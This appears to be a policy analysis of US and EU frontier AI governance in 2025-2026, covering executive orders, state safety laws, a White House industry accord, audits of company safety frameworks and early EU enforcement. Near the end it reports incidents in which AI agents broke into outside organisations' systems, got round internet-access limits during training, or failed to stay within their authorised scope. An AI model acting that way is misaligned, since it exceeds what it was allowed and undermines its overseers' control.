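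The AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, most of them about building data centres, speeding up adoption and exporting American technology. The recommendation most relevant to frontier developers was that the government test the most capable models for national security risks, in partnership with the companies. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which directs agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality". A developer can ignore that order if it is willing to give up federal customers.

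The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for the testing. It began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 NIST announced the institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

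CAISI cannot require access, and a developer can release a model whatever the tests find. But the agreements outlasted the order under which the institute had started work, perhaps because the government learns what the models can do and the companies get help from experts on weapons and cyberattacks. This is some evidence that voluntary testing can survive a change of president better than a reporting duty can, at least when it places little burden on the companies.

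### The December 2025 order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order required the attorney general to set up a team of government lawyers solely to fight state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from the money left over after building networks under BEAD, a federal broadband programme.

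The order can't cancel a state law. A federal statute, or a valid regulation issued under one, can override a state law, and a court can strike one down as unconstitutional. The president can send government lawyers to ask for such a ruling. He can also attach conditions to a grant if the statute that created it allows him to. Until a court or Congress acts, California's law still binds developers, even if the president dislikes it.

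The administration has also tried to use the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted", or overridden by federal law, to the extent that the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Courts could also disagree with the FTC's statement. The preemption argument seems weak against state laws on frontier safety, because there is little federal law on the subject for them to conflict with.

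Pressure has worked better than litigation so far. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated decisions. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law that relies on notices to consumers.

In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill by letter and didn't need to sue. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed the bill, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a 12 February letter in which the administration told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate. The letter was probably not the only reason, but it came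 from the legislators' own party. Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so the bill doesn't seem to have hurt him much with voters.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's executive order, and its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California.

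A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

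SB 53 explicitly covers developers' internal use of their models, while it is uncertain whether the EU's AI Act does. A large developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The state can't order the company to stop, but it may learn about a dangerous model before any customer can buy it.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which for a large developer is far less than the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover. The law also lets companies largely decide what their frameworks contain. Its main effect may be to make a company's published promises legally binding, so that skipping a safeguard it has written down breaks the law.

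New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, resembles California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring safety audits, and that California enacted laws in October 2026 creating a process to validate AI auditors. An outside auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, which is hard to tell from the framework alone.

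### Preemption in Congress

Congress could override state AI laws, but attempts have gone badly. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead. A bipartisan House draft in June would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers had signed a letter opposing the override.

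The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced in July. It covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. Its original text would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These areas are the core of state frontier safety laws, so the details of the federal replacement matter a great deal.

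On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the bar into "floor preemption", which lets state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

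The industry argues that companies can't follow fifty different sets of state rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. Few of those bills were about frontier safety. California and New York have much the same requirements for large developers, and a company that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP has the resources to report an incident to two offices. The argument is more convincing for smaller companies that face conflicting rules on, say, age verification.

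State lawmakers object mainly to a freeze on their laws with nothing to replace them. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud and children's safety. A federal statute with real duties might satisfy both him and the industry, but Congress has so far been unable to pass one.

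### Order 14409, clause by clause

Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is mostly about defending computer systems. Section 2 directs officials to strengthen government networks and to help hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. AI companies can choose whether to join. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new crime and places no duty on developers.

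Section 3 covers frontier developers. Section 3(a) requires officials to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects the government's most sensitive networks, designates models after consulting other officials. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted on the design of the process.

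A capability test avoids the weakness of the EU's compute threshold, which an efficient developer can stay under. But the NSA's test covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. Keeping the test classified makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just under the threshold, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA treats companies equally. The order provides for officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate".

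Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so they can fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

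The text in the Federal Register counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which may come well before its public release. Many reports, including WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government could get access from 1 September, two months before the public. The order doesn't say how long before the public the partners get the model, and it sets no minimum for the government's early access, so a single day would also fit the wording.

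The order also gives the government no power to act on what it finds. If NSA testers discovered that a model could break into a power grid, the framework would let them tell the developer and help choose who gets to patch their systems first, but they could not use the order to demand a delay.

Section 3(c), the clause against mandatory licensing, also rules out compulsory preclearance and permits. It limits only what officials can do under section 3 and leaves their powers under other laws intact. In June, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to two models despite this clause.

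According to PPC Land, the May draft, which Politico obtained and published on 22 May, had a 90-day window and already included the clearinghouse. WIRED reported that the administration shortened the window but made few other substantive changes, and that senior aides had persuaded Trump he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely.

The difference between 30 and 90 days could matter a good deal to a developer. If competitors release new models every few months, a model held back for 90 days may no longer be the best when it comes out. A 30-day wait is much less of a disadvantage, and some developers already give selected customers early access for about that long. The shorter wait also gives testers less time, though still a little more than the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests for evaluations.

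### The framework that outsiders can't read

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that, days before the deadline, it was still unclear how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model and whether it would really be voluntary. CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with industry the next day. The official gave no details of its contents.

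The White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It still had not published the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The government has decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a list of the hacking tasks it fears would be useful to hackers. It is harder to see why it should also keep secret how a developer applies, how long a review takes and who reads the results. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The large companies know what the government expects and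 can plan a release around it, while a smaller developer whose model turned out to be very good at hacking would learn what is expected only after setting a launch date.

### The accord of 29 September

The White House accord applies more widely than Order 14409. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes much of the one-page text, which contains four main commitments. Each company is to:

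- monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they act as intended) during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems;
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this.

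These commitments cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, and they apply while a model is still in training. But the company can choose its own auditor, who reports to the board, and the company doesn't promise to show the findings to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could both claim to meet the accord after audits of very different quality.

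The document has seven signatures, those of Trump and six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Reports have given different numbers of signatories, which may be because more people attended the meeting than signed. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

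Microsoft and Amazon have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign it but did sign the accord. Meta may prefer a single page that no regulator enforces to a long document that the AI Office will use to judge the company.

The accord leaves open whether its commitments should become law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Crowell & Moring compare it with the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from similar companies in July and September 2023, which led within months to an executive order with a reporting duty. The accord has so far led to more meetings. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, on 3 December the signatories set themselves deadlines for auditors and controls and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

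Competitors that meet regularly to agree on standards may violate antitrust law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly conspiring to slow development. A statute that required the same safety measures would largely remove this risk, because companies could comply without making an agreement with each other.

Trump had no slowdown in mind at the signing. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said, and he doubted there would be a second place.

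### Order 14434: a change of name

On the same day, Trump signed Order 14434, which replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order applies to the executive branch. Companies can call their products whatever they like, and agencies don't have to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

The order also gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" for Congress to consider. If Congress attached duties to the term, the definition would determine which companies had to meet them. Until then, the order's main effect on developers will be new wording in the contracts of those that sell to the government.

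### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report to him within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its vice chairs include FTC chair Andrew Ferguson. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance as a member and David Sacks, who helped stop the May draft, as an outside participant.

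The force has no power to regulate developers, but it may recommend that someone else do so. Under its reported charter, it is to consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. That would revive part of Biden's reporting scheme, but for incidents instead of training runs. The force is also to consider the consequences of excessive regulation, so its report could support or oppose such a requirement.

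Clayton has leaned towards accountability. In a 17 October interview reported in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he said, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat." He argued that a company is responsible when its AI system hacks a website, even if the system acted on its own. He also said he didn't want to hold developers back.

Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability at its first meeting. A council of presidential advisers under Sacks will study the risks separately. Trahan objected that Congress has not authorised the force, which is a fair description, since Trump created it by announcement and can end it the same way.

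### After the November elections

Two days after the midterm elections, the Justice Department announced a task force of its own. *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, a scathing commentary by Novak, describes the task force's job as protecting American AI from foreign actors and fraudsters who would compromise or misuse it. The task force therefore focuses more on people who attack or abuse the models than on how developers build them.

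If the current Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before the new one meets in January, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, as incoming committee leaders have promised to do. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' plans include investigating chip exports and asking AI companies what they have disclosed about safety incidents. A subpoena could reveal more about a developer's safety practices than any of Trump's orders has.

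Passing a law over the president's objection would be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some Republicans might well join them on AI, since one of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety and innovation is a Republican. But a binding federal statute is probably out of reach in the next two years unless Trump signs it or at least doesn't oppose it.

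### Is "voluntary" mandatory in practice?

Adam Thierer called the voluntary nature of Order 14409 a fiction. The order contains no penalty, so anyone who agrees with him has to explain how else refusing would hurt a developer.

The government has several such routes. It buys AI systems, decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and has shown with Anthropic that it can make a company take a model offline. Clayton's account of a later incident suggests how officials make requests after that. Describing how Anthropic's AI agents had submitted incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests, he said, "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there". He wanted the company to help the affected organisations fix their systems. He didn't cite a legal power in the interview, and officials may not need one with a company they have already forced to take a model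 offline.

Other evidence, however, suggests that developers have room to resist these requests. Trump called off the May signing after industry pushback, and the later version cut the review window to a third of its length, so companies had real bargaining power over the terms. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon went to the White House in September but did not sign the accord, apparently without penalty. Clayton's force is also considering making incident reporting mandatory, which it would have little reason to do if developers already felt bound to report everything.

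The best test would be to see what happened to a developer that declined a review. Outsiders can't do that while the White House keeps the framework secret, because they don't know who takes part, how long the reviews last or whether anyone has refused. Large American developers probably find it hard to refuse a specific request from this administration, especially if they have government contracts or recent incidents that hurt their reputations. A small open-weight developer has less to lose by refusing, and a Chinese one can ignore the framework.

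Even where informal pressure works, it is also a poor substitute for a minimum safety standard. Under a secret framework, a developer has to guess whether a rival spent 30 days with the NSA or only one day, so it is still tempted to hurry.

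## Audits of company documents: do the rules demand more than developers already did?

If the EU's Code of Practice mostly describes what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing, it adds little for them at first, but it could still bind a company that was doing less or stop the leaders from cutting back later. Outsiders can't watch developers at work, so researchers have scored the documents developers publish against a standard. By that measure, the Code requires much more than most developers had promised and somewhat more than the best of them had. There is far less evidence that the Code has changed what developers do.

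### What twelve companies had promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had kept that promise. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% if it met the criterion to the highest standard. Saying that the company "may" do something earned less than saying that it will.

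Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, so a low score doesn't prove that a company is reckless. But a hypothetical company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. That makes it hard to argue that stricter promises were impossible.

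Many of the criteria resemble requirements in the Code's safety chapter, so the scores give a rough idea of how much of the chapter was new in 2025.

| What the Code's safety chapter requires | What the twelve frameworks promised |
|---|---|
| A procedure for deciding whether a model may go ahead | Ten companies scored 50% or more |
| Security against theft of the model | The best provisions of all twelve, combined, would score 74% |
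| Work on all four main risks | Only Google DeepMind covered all four |
| Criteria for how much risk is acceptable | Every company scored below 25% for criteria that outsiders could check |
| Outside evaluators | No company scored above 25% for letting outsiders shape its tests |
| A search for risks beyond the main four | Nine companies scored zero, and none scored above 10% |
| Safeguards against loss of control | The median score was 6% |
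| Freedom for outside researchers to publish | All twelve scored zero on a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports |

The Code's basic structure was therefore familiar to developers, who already had frameworks, capability thresholds and procedures for deciding whether to release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of such documents, also found testing schedules, oversight plans and provisions for regular updates. The Code's six-month cycle had a precedent in Microsoft's promise to re-evaluate its models at least that often.

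The Code requires the most from leading developers on external evaluation. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that almost no company had truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said that outside testers finished after a period of broad use inside the company. A developer following the Code would have to give outside evaluators adequate access and show the AI Office the results.

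That requirement may be weaker in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that there are few qualified assessors, and the Code excuses a developer that searches early for one and finds none. Assessors also need the developer's cooperation to get access to its next model, so they have a reason to soften their conclusions.

For loss of control, most companies described research they hoped to do, probably because nobody has a proven method for preventing it yet. This gap differs from the others because the Code can't provide safeguards that researchers haven't invented.

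### An earlier test of unenforced promises

The voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 show what companies did when no regulator would check. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the fifteen companies that signed that year and Apple, which joined in 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two authors scored all the answers separately, agreed on 75.6% and settled the rest with their colleagues.

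OpenAI scored 83.3%, Anthropic 80%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon and Meta 66.7% each, and Apple 13.3%. The average for all sixteen companies was 53.3%.

Companies scored worst on protecting a model's parameters from theft, with an average of about 17% and eleven companies at zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public safety information with the US government.

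Some of the zeros are probably unfair, because companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public and most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish anything. Some of the high scores are too generous, since companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling them. Still, the scores vary enough to suggest that a common minimum would have affected many of these companies. The Code would also remove one excuse for saying nothing about security, because developers can describe it to the AI Office in confidence.

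### Signatories and the others

If signing the Code made companies more careful, signatories should have improved more than non-signatories. The first comparisons give little sign of that.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose about their models, found that companies that signed the Code averaged 11.2 points more than five that had not (AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney). Most of the difference came from disclosures about what happens to a model after release. The index gives two reasons to doubt that the Code caused the difference. The Code came out midway through work on the index, and nobody could yet fine a company for breaking the Act. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

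*MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark of language models for the public sector, found an even smaller difference when it rated the openness of 39 models. The 18 from signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories did better mainly on documents about permitted uses, which a company selling access to its models needs anyway. They were no more open about training data or the cost of computing.

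Both studies measure transparency, which matters less to the Code's safety chapter than testing and security do. The Future of Life Institute's index is more relevant to that chapter. Seven experts graded companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3 in six areas, including risk assessment and safety frameworks. The July 2026 scores can be compared with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

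| Company | Code of Practice | December 2025 | July 2026 | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Signed | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | Refused | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | Not signed | 1.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | 0.98 | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes |
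| DeepSeek | Not signed | 1.02 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Signed | Not rated | 0.33 | No |

In July the five signatories had an average safety score of 1.59, compared with 0.89 for the other four companies. But among the eight companies in both editions, signatories and non-signatories declined by almost the same amount over the seven months between editions, an average of 0.16 and 0.17 points respectively. Only Meta, which had refused to sign, improved.

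This comparison is a weak test. xAI accounts for most of the signatories' decline, and without it the signatories' scores barely changed. The institute also added two questions about harm and military use between the editions, which could have lowered everyone's score. The non-signatories have to obey the Act too, and Meta has to publish a framework under California's SB 53, which might explain part of its improvement.

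The grades also reflect the institute's own views. It campaigns for stricter AI rules, and it grades companies partly on whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether they answered its survey. Its grades for safety frameworks are not fully independent of the work by Stelling and colleagues, because the institute borrowed the questions and much of the evidence from their organisation, SaferAI. The scores are better for identifying a company with no framework than for judging whether OpenAI is safer than Google.

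### The laggards

Minimum requirements should matter most to the companies that do least, and Mistral, a European company, is one of them. It promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and later signed the Code, which requires one. It still hadn't published a framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence, and it ranked last of the nine companies the institute assessed.

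Mistral isn't necessarily breaking the Code. It may have given the AI Office an unpublished framework, and the duties for its older models don't apply until August 2027. Mistral is a good test of the AI Office's new powers, because the EU can hardly claim to have a minimum safety standard if its own leading developer doesn't meet it.

xAI's signature had no visible effect on its framework. The company published a weaker framework in August 2025, around the time it signed the safety chapter. Stelling and colleagues compared it with the version from February. The earlier text had committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards, while the new one said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this became something xAI "may" do. The company removed the specific capability thresholds in its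 draft too, after releasing a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities.

DeepSeek and Alibaba made no promise in Seoul and have published no framework. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not answer the institute's latest survey, so their low scores partly reflect a lack of disclosure. A company that tests its models carefully but doesn't report it would look much like one that doesn't test them.

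Rules also seem to affect what companies write before anyone enforces them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* linked the change to the Code's list of risks. But the same revision made other promises vaguer. The old framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function", which gives outsiders less to hold the company to.

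### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers have also been cutting back their safety commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3 (February 2026) dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

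Anthropic published a long explanation of the change, and Stelling and colleagues credited the company for doing so in an updated version of their study. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was harsher, writing that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's panel concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

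Anthropic's previous policy already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without similar ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a Meta model could fall below it if a rival's model were equally dangerous. OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

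The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents little by withholding a similar model, and it loses customers to a less careful competitor. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at this kind of disadvantage.

The trouble is that each company's exception becomes part of the next company's baseline. Suppose three developers each allow themselves 10% more risk than the most dangerous model on the market, and they release their models one after another:

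1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 ≈ 1.33

The third model is about 33% more dangerous than the one the developers started from, though each developer followed its own rule. Real companies don't measure risk this precisely, which makes the drift harder to notice. Having several dangerous models on the market may also be worse than having one, since an attacker can pick the one with the weakest safeguards.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a voluntary system that was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. This erosion is the best argument for rules that only require what leading companies already do. Such rules change little at first, but they can stop a company from going back on a promise when a competitor catches up.

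Under the Code, a signatory must hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable, even if a rival has released its own. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office will have to decide whether those criteria may loosen when a competitor releases a riskier model. If the Office allows this, the duty to hold back a model could become as flexible as the voluntary promises.

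### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic weakened its promise, it and OpenAI both paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. No reported legal order required them to do so. The pauses followed incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped restrictions.

OpenAI suspended part of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

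The September pause was broader. After an agent got round limits on its internet access during training on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October, after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

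These decisions count against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. The Future of Life Institute noted that in June both companies had endorsed a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. They then paused alone, on a smaller scale. The decisions also count against an accusation by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, who said in its summary of the July index that companies were planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI withheld at least one model that failed its safety tests.

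Still, the companies were responding to damage that had already happened, and they had selfish reasons to stop. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers exposes its developer to lawsuits and investigations. The AI Office had also just gained the power to impose fines, so the law may have encouraged the pauses even though nobody ordered them. It is harder to predict how a company would respond to a hypothetical danger with a competitor a few weeks behind. The companies also chose what to stop and when to resume, and no outsider had to agree that the problem was fixed.

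### What the documents leave out

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks would have been a poor guide to what the companies did in August. Documents can also promise more than a company does. xAI promised to share its evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model's tests and risks. Document audits can't show whether a company keeps its promises or whether its safeguards work. A company can score well for hiring an outside auditor even if it chooses one who doesn't understand the models.

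Scores can also change because the raters change their method. Semafor reported that Meta overtook Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings between October 2024 and July 2025, after scoring half as much as Google DeepMind in the first round. But SaferAI counted all of a company's public documents in the first round and only its framework later, which lowers the scores of companies that publish a lot of research outside their frameworks. AI Lab Watch, a separate project that looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

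*Silent Revision* (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' explanations of the changes, and found that readers generally can't work out from the public record what changed and why. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a company deleted a threshold because it had learned to measure the risk better or because its next model would have exceeded that threshold.

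The bigger difficulty is working out what companies would have done without the law. All the large developers that sell in Europe are subject to the Act, so researchers have no similar group of unregulated companies to compare them with. Developers also knew for years that the rules were coming. They might have written better frameworks in 2024 because they expected regulation, or because customers, employees and governments wanted them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, between the start of the Act's duties and the start of its fines, which makes it even harder to separate the effects of the two laws.

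One clue is that the compliance document from Anthropic, the company with the highest score, covered less than Anthropic had already promised voluntarily. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because it was the more comprehensive of the two. Anthropic cut back that policy two months after publishing the framework.

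The AI Office could learn much more than these studies have, because it can ask companies for records of what they did before enforcement began in August 2026. If it published even a summary comparing company practices before and after that date, outsiders could begin to see which safeguards companies had added and which they had only renamed.

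## The enforcement record and the 2026 safety incidents

The AI Office has so far used only its mildest power, which is to ask companies for information. As of 4 December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluation, corrective order or fine under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. During the year, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own, using software tools) got into the computer systems of several outside organisations while their developers were testing them or using them internally. The Act is difficult to apply to these incidents because most of its duties begin when a model is released.

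### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first letters on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives that date. It fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had first used its powers that week. The other reported date, 29 August, probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

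Accounts also differ on whether companies had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". EU regulators distinguish a simple request from one they issue by formal decision. According to Euractiv, companies have a legal duty to answer, but if one doesn't, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company for ignoring that. So the August letters were simple requests, and the Commission couldn't immediately fine a company for not replying, though it could for a misleading answer. Virkkunen said in November that every company had replied.

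The letters on safety asked how developers secure their models and buildings to prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. Theft protection and outside evaluation are two of the areas where audits of public documents found the least, so the answers could fill a gap. The Commission hasn't published them or named the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received letters, and that others hadn't because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

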